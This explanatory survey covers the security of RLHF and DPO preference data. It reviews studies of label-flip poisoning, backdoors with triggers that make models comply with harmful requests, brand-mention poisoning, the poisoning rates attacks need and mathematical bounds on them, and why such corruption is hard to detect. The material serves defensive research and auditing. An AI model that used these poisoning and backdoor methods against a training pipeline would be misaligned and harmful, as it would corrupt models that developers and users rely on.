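# Security of RLHF and machine-learning data pipelines: data poisoning, tampering with feedback, and how they are detected

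## How human feedback becomes a change in a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts an AI model so that it produces answers people rate highly. A developer first trains the model to continue text, using an enormous collection of writing (pretraining). The resulting model is fluent but poor at answering questions. All later training is called post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into instruction fine-tuning, where the model imitates examples of good answers; preference fine-tuning, where it learns from people's choices between answers; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks its answers. RLHF belongs to preference fine-tuning, and it became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

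All of these stages depend on data, and much of it comes from people the developer has never met, such as contractors, users and writers of web pages. Data poisoning means deliberately changing or adding training data to change the resulting model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2 E2025, gives the field a common vocabulary. It dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. It also names RLHF among the stages open to poisoning, partly because developers may choose to gather RLHF data from a large number of people.

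### From a choice to a stored record

Suppose a developer wants its model to explain rental contracts better. The model receives a prompt, such as a question about subletting, and generates two answers. An annotator reads both and chooses one. Annotators are typically paid workers, often contractors, within what *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes as a managed data production system. Some labelling screens let them indicate the strength of their preference on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. An early Anthropic project used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties. Before training, developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won, as Anthropic did. The result is a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the two answers, and a label showing which one the annotator preferred.

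The label records only which answer the annotator marked as better. Both answers about subletting might be wrong, with one clearer or less wrong than the other. Labels are therefore hard to audit, because a reviewer who checks the facts may still be unable to tell whether the annotator chose honestly.

Developers usually buy preference data from specialist vendors. Lambert describes a small contract, worth roughly $500,000, in which the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than the later ones, since both sides are still working out what a good label looks like. After delivery, the developer cleans the data by removing duplicates and faulty records, and uses versioning to keep track of successive copies of the dataset. *Towards Secure MLOps*, a 2025 survey of the software that machine-learning teams use to move data and models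 from one stage to the next, places both steps before model development. By the time training begins, the annotator's choice has passed through a vendor's platform, a file transfer, the developer's storage and at least one filtering script, any of which could alter it.

### The reward model

Human choices are too few and too slow to guide training directly, so the usual form of RLHF fits a second model to them. This reward model reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. Its mathematics comes from a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

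$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to that prompt. The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If $y_1$ scores 1 point higher than $y_2$, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0.

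Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become probable. For each pair it lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer marked as the winner and $y_l$ the one marked as the loser. A label flip reverses those two marks and leaves the text alone. Suppose the reward model already scores the better answer 1 point higher. With the honest label the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap with a force of 0.27 (the slope of the loss). With the flipped label the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap with a force of 0.73. So the false record pushes nearly three times as hard as the true one would have, in the wrong direction, although a single record among many thousands is still a small push.

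The developer now lets the language model write new answers, has the reward model score them, and updates the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In symbols, training seeks the largest value of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score. In the second, $\pi_\theta$ is the model under training ($\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers), $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two differ in the probabilities they give to answers. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily this difference is penalized. The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only on answers resembling those it learned from.

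The reward model scores answers that no annotator ever saw, so an error it learns from a few hundred pairs can spread to other prompts. This matters both to attackers and to anyone trying to trace them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that the same applies to unintentional distortions, because the language model optimises against whatever the reward model has learned, which can amplify the fault.

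### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective above, whose best solution has a known form. Turning that solution around expresses the score of an answer through the language model itself:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

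The term $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from another for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting the rest into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log \rho_w - \log \rho_l)\big)\big]$$

Here, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The ratio $\rho_w$ is the probability that the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, gives to the preferred answer $y_w$, divided by the probability that the frozen reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, gives to it. $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected answer $y_l$. As before, $\sigma$ produces a probability, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model.

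At the start the two models are identical, both ratios equal 1, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the bracket inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times (\log 2 - \log 0.5)$, about 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.626. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, and Rafailov and colleagues show that pairs the model currently ranks the wrong way round receive more weight. If an attacker flips a label, the same updates favor the worse answer, and the attacker doesn't have to write any text. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes such attacks as practically plausible because they do not require adding many new pairs to the dataset.

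DPO also removes the chance to test a reward model's scoring before it affects the language model, because DPO trains the language model directly on the labels.

Some feedback rates a single answer instead of comparing two. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down shows whether a user liked an answer, but not what the user would have liked better. RLVR uses no outside preference labels. Instead, a program checks each answer, and in the version that *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes, training favours the answers that score well relative to others in the same group.

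### Evaluation, release and the next round

A newly trained model is only a candidate for release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, describes the checks OpenAI ran on candidates at the time. Staff tested the candidate on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding and conversation, and experienced employees talked with it. Safety evaluations could block a launch. Finally, OpenAI gave the candidate to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use.

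After a model is released, users give more feedback and the cycle repeats. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT. In the last of these, it used user ratings both as a reward signal during training and as a measure in testing before launch. A group of users who skewed their ratings could in principle affect both the training and the test results.

### What counts as tampering

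In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker wants and what the attacker controls. An availability attack makes a model worse at everything. Targeted poisoning changes its behaviour on a small number of chosen inputs. A backdoor is behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Backdoors require more from the attacker, who must influence the training data and later get the trigger into the finished model's input. They are also hard to find by ordinary testing, because the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. The report reserves the term model poisoning for attacks in which someone alters the model's parameters directly, whether or not they also alter the data.

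Studies of these attacks often use two measures. The poisoning rate is the share of training records that the attacker controls. It can mislead when reported without the number of those records, since 100 false pairs are 1% of a dataset of 10,000 pairs but 0.01% of a dataset of a million. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the poisoned model behaves as the attacker intended.

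The word "integrity" has two meanings. Data or software have integrity if nobody has changed them without authorisation. NIST's "integrity violation" concerns the AI system's behaviour, and occurs when an attacker forces the system to work against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants. Either kind of integrity can be breached without the other. An intruder who alters a thousand records has breached the integrity of the data even if the model is unharmed. An annotator who lies is authorised to enter labels, so checking that the file has not changed since the annotator saved it will not detect the false labels.

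Stealing a preference dataset or a model's weights differs from tampering because it breaches confidentiality without changing how the model behaves. NIST classifies this breach as a "privacy compromise". An attacker can still use knowledge of the stolen data or model to tamper more effectively later.

Honest error is harder to separate from tampering, because a reversed label looks the same whether the annotator was tired, ignorant or bribed. Yang and colleagues roughly distinguish random noise from strategically chosen flips, but honest errors can also follow a pattern. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that annotators' inconsistency was systematic and leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.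 A pattern in the errors is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and a filter that drops unusual raters can change what a model learns even when nobody has tampered with the data.

### Who can alter what

The people who can influence the data differ greatly in which parts of the pipeline they can affect. People who write on the public web are at the opposite extreme from annotators. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that these outsiders can plant lasting behaviour through pretraining text, whereas poisoning a later stage requires access to some later part of the pipeline. *Security Analysis of ChatGPT* (2025) lists malicious insiders who insert samples directly into internal training pipelines. The table's limits on what each person can see are based on the usual division of work, and individual companies will differ.

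| Who | What they control | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Labels on the pairs they receive; sometimes the prompts and written comments | Other annotators' labels, the filtering rules, the rest of the training data |
| Ordinary user | Their own prompts, thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices | Whether the developer trains on a given rating, and how much weight it carries |
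| Data supplier | The choice and instruction of annotators; every record in a batch before delivery | Which records the buyer discards, data from rival suppliers, training settings |
| Tool operator | Records in the labelling, storage or tracking software they run; sometimes saved models | Filtering and evaluation that the developer does on other systems |
| Insider at the developer | Data, filters, training code or tests, as far as their permissions reach | Systems beyond their permissions, and checks that colleagues run separately |
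| Publisher of upstream text | Web pages or public datasets that a developer may collect | Whether the developer collected the text, whether it survived filtering, all later training |

An outsider who steals a password can gain the same access as a tool operator or an insider. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) cites work by IBM's X-Force security group on widely used commercial platforms, where attackers with valid credentials could both steal and poison training data.

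What an attacker knows, shown in the right-hand column, also affects how much an experiment proves. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack "white-box" when the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its settings, and "black-box" when the attacker knows little or nothing about them. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to find out how much damage is possible in the worst case. A result that depends on full knowledge of the dataset applies far more to a well-placed insider than to a contractor who sees one pair at a time.

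## False labels from annotators and in preference datasets

In 2023 researchers began to test whether a dishonest annotator could steer a model through the preference pairs used to train it. These experiments, and nearly all that followed, were laboratory tests in which researchers corrupted part of a public preference dataset and trained an open model, whose weights anyone can download, on the result. The open models had at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and none of these studies documents an attack on a product in use.

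### Making a model long-winded

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model give longer answers. Providers commonly charge by the token (a word or piece of a word), so longer answers cost users more. The team also wanted the model to stay harmless, because a visible loss of safety would reveal the attack.

The researchers started from LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and trained a reward model on the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 preference pairs. They then trained the language model against it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. The attack flipped 5% of the labels, or about 16,000, which is more than one annotator is likely to supply.

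RankPoison picks its pairs deliberately. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than an honestly trained one on 73.1% of test prompts, and its average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86. A cruder version, which also favoured longer answers but picked its pairs at random, reached 57.1% and 74 tokens. Two equally wordy models would score about 50%, so the cruder attack had only a modest effect. As a side effect, it raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% for RankPoison. RankPoison lowered the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer by just one percentage point, a change that few developers would investigate.

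A backdoor version of RankPoison had more side effects. The model's answers were longer than the honest model's on 70.2% of prompts with the trigger and 54.4% without it. Harmful answers to prompts without the trigger also rose from 8.5% to 14.3%, which ordinary testing might catch. At a poisoning rate of 1%, RankPoison no longer beat random flips on both length and harmlessness. The one defence the team tried, discarding the 5% of records with the highest loss, cut the original attack's share of longer answers from 73.1% to 65.3% but left the model more harmful than before. RankPoison also assumes an attacker who can read the whole dataset.

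An attacker with a narrower aim can succeed by flipping fewer labels. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, an overlapping team, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), tried to make reward models favour or disfavour particular outcomes. In their safety test on LLaMA-7B, the attack succeeded nearly every time with 0.3% of the labels flipped, and the defences they tried left that success rate almost unchanged. Success varied widely in their other tests, on simulated robot control, Atari games and product recommendations, where many of the successful attacks required flipping between 1% and 10% of the labels.

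### A backdoor that must survive two stages

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers an annotator who both writes prompts and labels answers. The annotator wants the trained model to comply with any harmful request that contains a trigger, so they add the trigger to their own prompts and label the more harmful answer as better. Rando and Tramèr simulated this attack on LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public preference dataset, HH-RLHF, which has about 42,500 pairs.

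The reward model was easy to corrupt. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on unpoisoned data scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. After the researchers poisoned 0.5% of the training pairs (212 records), accuracy with the trigger fell to 42.5%, so the model scored the harmful answer higher in most pairs. With 5% poisoned, it fell to 28%. Accuracy without the trigger stayed at about 74% throughout.

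Corrupting the language model took ten times as much poisoned data as corrupting the reward model. After PPO, the backdoor appeared only when at least 5% of the records, or about 2,100, were poisoned, and this threshold was the same for the larger and smaller models. Rando and Tramèr considered 5% probably impractical for a real attacker.

Corrupting the language model takes more poisoned data than corrupting the reward model because the attacker's prompts and labels train the reward model directly, whereas during reinforcement learning the attacker cannot directly change the answers or their scores. The corrupted reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the language model writes one, and a model just trained on harmless conversations seldom does. Both stages use the same prompts in this set-up, so at a poisoning rate of 0.5% only one prompt in 200 carries the trigger during PPO,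 compared with one in 20 at 5%. A higher rate therefore strengthens the reward model's preference for harmful answers on triggered prompts and gives the language model more chances to be rewarded for them.

When Rando and Tramèr ran PPO twice over the data, a poisoning rate of 3% was enough to implant a backdoor, although it was weaker than at 5%. An attack confined to a single harmful topic also worked at 3%, but it spread little to other topics. Reinforcement learning did help the attacker by extending the backdoor to unseen prompts and topics. This did not happen when the researchers used the same poisoned data only for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers.

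The 5% figure depends on prompts being reused and on nobody checking the labels. The answers in HH-RLHF also came from Anthropic's models, not the LLaMA models under test, so the threshold could differ in a pipeline that collects fresh data during training.

An attacker who can influence the language model before reinforcement learning starts can use that later stage to their advantage. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make FLAN-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, mention a chosen company, organisation or group favourably or unfavourably, without using a trigger. They added 3,500 new pairs to a dataset of 349,000 drawn from Reddit votes (1%) and, in a separate test, 2,000 pairs to 44,000 from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF (4.6%). They also put the planted answers into the supervised fine-tuning data, so the model was already producing some of the wanted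 mentions when reinforcement learning began.

In each round of that training, the model wrote 32 answers to every prompt and was then trained on the one the reward model scored highest. In most experiments, a single round at least doubled the frequency of the mentions the attacker wanted. After three rounds, 18 of 24 attacks met the researchers' standard for success, which required these mentions to be increasing and to appear in at least 10% of answers. Ten of the twelve attacks seeking favourable mentions reached 95% or more. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and five of the attacks seeking them stayed at or below 3%. The most successful attacks would be the easiest to notice, because the model brought up the same subject even where it was irrelevant.

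When Baumgärtner and colleagues used an unpoisoned reward model to choose among the answers, it picked few of the planted mentions until these made up the majority. They therefore recommend drawing the data for the two stages from different sources. This protects against an attacker who reaches only one stage, but reinforcement learning is not itself a safeguard. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), Lai, Carlini and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on clean data raised the success rate of planted behaviour from at most 0.2% to between 40% and 98% on the kinds of input used in training.

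### Why fewer records can be enough under DPO

DPO trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, which removes an obstacle that Rando and Tramèr's attacker faced. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of backdoor on the same harmlessness data, using Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 billion parameters. They report that poisoning 0.5% of the data, again about 212 records, was enough to produce harmful answers.

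That figure holds only when the attacker chooses the records well. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned models' answers from 1 to 5. When the researchers poisoned a random 0.5% of the records and trained Llama 2 for five passes over the data, the rating was 2.3, the same as with 0.1%. Poisoning a well-chosen 0.5% gave 3.4, the same as poisoning a random 4%, and a well-chosen 4% gave 4.2. With random selection, DPO needed roughly as much poison as PPO had, and most of the reduction in poison came from choosing the records well.

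When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only the most harmful conversations, they corrupted the reward model about as badly as when they picked conversations at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the two levels of learning in PPO make this kind of targeting less effective. Under DPO, by contrast, an attacker who can estimate how a record affects the training loss has also estimated how it affects the finished model.

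To make that estimate, an attacker would need the access of an insider or a data supplier, because the researchers ranked the records using a model trained on the clean version of the entire dataset. The ranking also depended on the model. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% most influential records, but Llama 2's had almost no overlap with either. An attacker who guessed wrongly about which model the developer would train could lose much of the advantage.

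Training settings also affected the attack's success. When well-chosen poisoned records made up 0.5% of the data, the harmfulness rating was 2.1 after two passes over the data and 3.4 after five. Lowering $\beta$, which sets the penalty for moving away from the model's reference copy, made the attack more effective, as one would expect if the penalty were limiting how much the model learned from the false labels.

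Without a trigger, the attack needed far more false labels. Even with careful selection, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip about 25% of the labels to match what random flips achieved at 50%, and they call this impractical. The trigger probably makes such a difference because no honest pair contains it, whereas honest pairs contradict the false ones when the attacker wants harmful behaviour on all prompts. RankPoison made answers longer with only 5% of labels flipped and no trigger, but honest harmlessness labels do not directly oppose longer answers. How far the attacker's goal conflicts with the rest of the data can therefore matter as much as the poisoning rate.

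Three methods for finding suspicious records, all developed for image classifiers, missed most of the poisoned records in these tests. Researchers have since begun to study the problem mathematically. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), for example, analyses how flipped labels affect DPO.

A more recent experiment gives reason for caution about low thresholds. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a DPO run on HH-RLHF in which 10% of the pairs favoured answers with a negative stance toward AI. After one pass over the data, the attack succeeded on 30% of new prompts with a Pythia model and on 7% with a Qwen model. Both models gave the planted answer a higher probability than the other answer in nearly all of the poisoned training pairs, but this preference only partly carried over to the text they generated. A developer or an attacker who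 measures only how the model ranks pairs will overestimate the effect on its output.

### Which models and goals were most susceptible

The studies above tested a few models each, with different goals and measures. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the same set of attacks on 21 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, mostly using DPO. Every attack used a trigger, and the poisoned models behaved almost normally without it.

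In one group of tests, the attacker wanted the model to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration. The researchers poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF by adding mentions of the chosen subject to preferred answers. The trigger raised the frequency of mentions by an average of 0.7 to 82 percentage points across the four subjects, depending on the model.

In the other group, the attacker wanted to lower one quality of the answers. The researchers poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback, a public dataset with separate ratings for helpfulness, instruction-following, truthfulness and honesty. A separate reward model scored the results. When the trigger was present, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points and instruction-following by 15 to 47, while truthfulness fell by 2 to 20 and honesty by no more than 12. An attacker could therefore use a trigger to make a model unhelpful much more easily than to make it dishonest.

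Larger models were not consistently better protected. The table shows the average rise in mentions for the smallest and largest models tested in each of six families (B stands for billion parameters).

| Model family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 8 points (0.5B) | 78 points (14B) |
| Qwen-1.5 | 37 points (4B) | 82 points (14B) |
| OLMo | 10 points (1B) | 15 points (7B) |
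| Gemma-2 | 11 points (2B) | 9 points (9B) |
| Yi-1.5 | 2 points (6B) | 1 point (9B) |
| Llama 2 | 67 points (7B) | 12 points (13B) |

These numbers are a poor guide to which model is safe. With Llama-3-8B, the same procedure added 86 points for Trump and only 6 for Tesla. When Fu and colleagues changed only the trigger, the Tesla figure for that model ranged from 5 to 97. A low score may therefore mean only that the test used a weak trigger. In 2025 Fu and colleagues published a revised version covering 22 models, with the more specific conclusion that greater size does not always help and that its influence differs between model families.

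Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a formula to the results. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8B it is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that mention Tesla and $r$ is the poisoning rate, both written as fractions. With natural logarithms, this gives 0.06% of answers with no poison, 0.25% at a rate of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Fu and colleagues take the relationship as evidence that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. For this model and subject, however, the formula shows very little effect at low rates and then a steep climb. It is also only a rough guide. For Tesla and Qwen-1.5-14B, the corresponding formula gives about 6% at a rate of 3%, where the main experiment measured 65%.

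Changing the training method helped a little. On Llama-2-7B, the average damage to helpfulness and harmlessness was 30 points with DPO, 29 with rDPO (a variant meant to tolerate noisy labels) and 23 with IPO (a variant designed to reduce overfitting). As late as October 2026, Yang and colleagues described a gap in research on training methods that withstand label flips aimed at a particular target.

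The backdoors also responded to paraphrases of the trigger that the researchers had not planted, though much less well than to the original. When the trigger was a date, later dates that were absent from the training data also activated the behaviour. A developer who finds one trigger and filters out that exact wording may leave part of the backdoor working.

### Random errors and faulty software

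An attacker who only wants to spoil a dataset could flip labels at random. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured the effect on two small reward models trained on HH-RLHF, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Halving the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers required random flips in 16% of the pairs for the smaller model and 33% for the larger, far more than the targeted attacks needed. Errors concentrated in one part of the data did much more harm than the same number spread at random.

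Crude sabotage takes many false labels, but it can still be hard to detect. With 10% of the labels wrong, the smaller reward model's accuracy on test pairs dropped by only 0.9 percentage points. With half the labels wrong, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers was no better than choosing at random, yet the scores kept rising as the number of answers grew.

Wu also tested whether annotators would notice if the software reversed their choices. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI answers and then explained each choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to object in 91% of these cases, and many wrote a justification for the rejected answer. The page showed only one answer, so showing both might have exposed more of the swaps. Even so, a compromised labelling tool could probably reverse many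 labels without complaints from annotators.

UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, contained wrong labels on a large scale by accident. Staff at Argilla, which makes data-labelling software, were browsing the dataset when they noticed answers with the top rating of 10 beside highly negative written critiques. They traced the mismatch to a scoring bug and found hundreds of affected examples in a quick search. According to Wu, correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples, and the bug was found only through manual inspection, months after the dataset's release. By then the faulty scores had also been used in the preference data for Zephyr, an open chat model.

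## How far a limited number of false labels can move a model

An experiment shows what one attack did to one model, but a developer deciding whether to accept a batch of labels also needs to know the worst that any attack of that size could do. Since 2025, several teams have studied mathematically how much an attacker can change the trained model by reversing K of the N labels in a preference dataset or adding new pairs to it. Their firmest results apply to models much simpler than a chatbot.

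### The effect of one flip

Most of this work uses a log-linear model. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a fixed list of numbers, its feature vector $\psi(x,y)$, whose length is at most 1. Training adjusts only a list of weights, $\theta$, and the model gives each answer the probability

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot \psi(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\theta \cdot \psi(x,y')}}$$

For a preference pair, let $v = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$ be the feature difference between the preferred and rejected answers. If the reference model has the same form, with weights $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the DPO loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(z)$, where $z = \beta(\theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}})\cdot v$.

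Training moves the weights against the gradient, a vector that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest and how steeply it rises. With the honest label, the pair's gradient is $-\beta(1-\sigma(z))\,v$. With the flipped label, it is $\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v$. The flip therefore shifts the gradient by

$$\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v + \beta\,(1-\sigma(z))\,v = \beta v$$

The shift does not depend on the weights, so it is the same at the first step of training as at the last. Likewise, in the rental-contract example, the strengths of the opposing forces from the honest and flipped labels add up to 1, whatever the gap in scores.

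*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, by Yang, Xu and Lai, uses the fact that flipping a preference label in DPO shifts that pair's loss gradient by a fixed vector. Because DPO averages the loss over N pairs, K flips shift the gradient by the sum of K such vectors, divided by N. Each vector is $\beta$ times a feature difference of length at most 2, so the total shift is at most $2\beta K/N$. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and 1% of the labels flipped, the bound is 0.002.

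The shift reaches this limit only if all the flips push in the same direction. Suppose no single flip has an effect longer than $B$, and the similarity between the directions of any two flips is at most $\mu$, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (parallel). The combined effect of K flips, before dividing by N, is then at most

$$B\sqrt{K + \mu K(K-1)}$$

For 100 flips, this gives $10B$ when $\mu$ is 0, about $33B$ when it is 0.1, and $100B$ when it is 1. An attacker can therefore move the model less when the comparisons in the dataset are varied than when many pairs differ in the same way.

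The assumption of fixed features doesn't hold when a full language model is trained, because training also changes how the model represents text. Flipping a label still shifts the gradient by an exact amount, but that amount now depends on the current weights, so a calculation made before training gradually becomes less accurate. The proofs also rely on a loss with a well-defined lowest point, whereas training a large network can produce different final weights depending on the initial ones. In practice, the theory applies most closely to a reward model in which the developer trains only the last layer, because the reward is then a weighted sum of fixed features and the shift from each flip stays fixed.

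### How many false labels an attacker needs

Suppose an attacker wants training to end at a particular set of weights, $\theta^\dagger$. At that point the honest data would still be pulling the model away, with a total gradient $g^\dagger$. The flips must cancel this pull, and each contributes at most $2\beta$, so exact success requires

$$K \ge \frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert}{2\beta}$$

For example, with 10,000 pairs, $\beta$ at 0.1, and an average honest gradient of length 0.001 at the target, the total pull is 10 and the attacker needs at least 50 flips. With 100,000 pairs of the same kind, the pull is 100 and the minimum is 500 flips. In this setting, the formula sets a minimum share of the labels (here 0.5%), so collecting more honest data raises the number of flips an attacker must make.

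*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* points out that a smaller $\beta$ reduces the effect of each flipped label, so an attacker needs more flips to cancel a given pull on the model. This gives a developer little protection, because $\beta$ also multiplies the gradients of the honest pairs. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments on language models, lowering $\beta$ made the attack more effective.

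An attacker needs at least the minimum number of flips, but one limited to existing pairs may need far more, or may find that no combination reaches the target. Deciding whether a suitable combination exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

The paper's tests used small subsets of Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset derived from Reddit. The researchers chose a set of labels to flip, defined the target by the effect of those flips, and checked whether their algorithms could recover the set. In a test with 50 pairs, the algorithms recovered all seven flips, and the resulting model was about 19 times as far from the honestly trained model as from the target. Because every test was designed to have a successful attack, the results do not show how many flips a freely chosen target would require.

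#### Adding pairs instead of flipping them

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can add preference pairs but cannot change existing ones. This attacker knows the whole training set-up and can write a pair with any feature difference, which is much more than an annotator can do.

For RLHF with a linear reward model, they prove an upper bound on the number of added pairs that the cheapest attack needs. For single answers, as opposed to longer sequences of actions, it is approximately

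$$\frac{\lambda \lVert \omega^\dagger \rVert^2 + 2\bar{n}\,\lVert \omega^\dagger \rVert}{0.28}$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the number of existing pairs, $\omega^\dagger$ is the list of reward-model weights the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights. If $\omega^\dagger$ has length 1 and $\lambda$ is small, the result is about seven added pairs for every existing one.

Their upper bound for DPO also grows with the existing dataset. For DPO they have a lower bound as well, roughly

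$$\frac{\lambda}{0.28}\,\big(\lVert \theta^\dagger - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \rVert - \sqrt{\epsilon'}\big)^2 - \bar{n}$$

where $\epsilon'$ is the error the attacker will tolerate. With $\lambda$ at 1, a target at a distance of 20 from the reference model and a negligible tolerance, an attacker starting from an empty dataset needs about 1,440 pairs. Once the dataset already holds more than that, the formula drops below zero and gives no information. Real preference datasets are usually much larger. The bound also depends on a penalty, set by $\lambda$, that Nika and colleagues add to the DPO loss. The ordinary loss has no such term, and without it the lower bound disappears.

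Nika and colleagues compare the lower bound for DPO with the upper bound for RLHF and conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target gets further from the reference model. The comparison is informative only where the lower bound is positive, which requires a very distant target or a small dataset. It therefore does not conflict with the language-model experiments in which planting a backdoor took fewer well-chosen records under DPO than under RLHF.

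#### The cheapest set of flips

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, looked for the smallest number of flips that an annotator who can only set labels would need to produce a given reward model. Their reward model scores answers using n fixed features, and what it learns from N labeled pairs of answers depends on only n combined quantities. When N is much larger than n, many different sets of labels lead to the same reward model, so an attacker may be able to get the same result with fewer flips. In tests on artificial data, such reductions appeared once there were about five times as many pairs as features. Other things being equal, a reward model with richer features takes at least as many flips to attack.

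Kusaka and colleagues then applied their method to RankPoison, the attack that lengthens answers by flipping 5% of the labels. They trained three language models with DPO on each dataset. The method reduced the number of flips by 8% to 13% on PKU-SafeRLHF and by 20% to 30% on HH-RLHF. The HH-RLHF attacks still needed roughly 5,600 to 6,400 false labels, and they were less effective. For example, answers from Llama-2-13B grew by 127% instead of 163%. The method did not reduce the number of flips on a third dataset, which had fewer training pairs than the models had features.

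The theory behind these results makes the idealised assumptions that an attacker can change a label by a fraction, as if many annotators had voted on each pair, and that training finds the best possible reward model. It can still help a developer estimate which reward models an untrusted annotator could produce by labelling a given number of pairs.

#### Why the results seem to disagree

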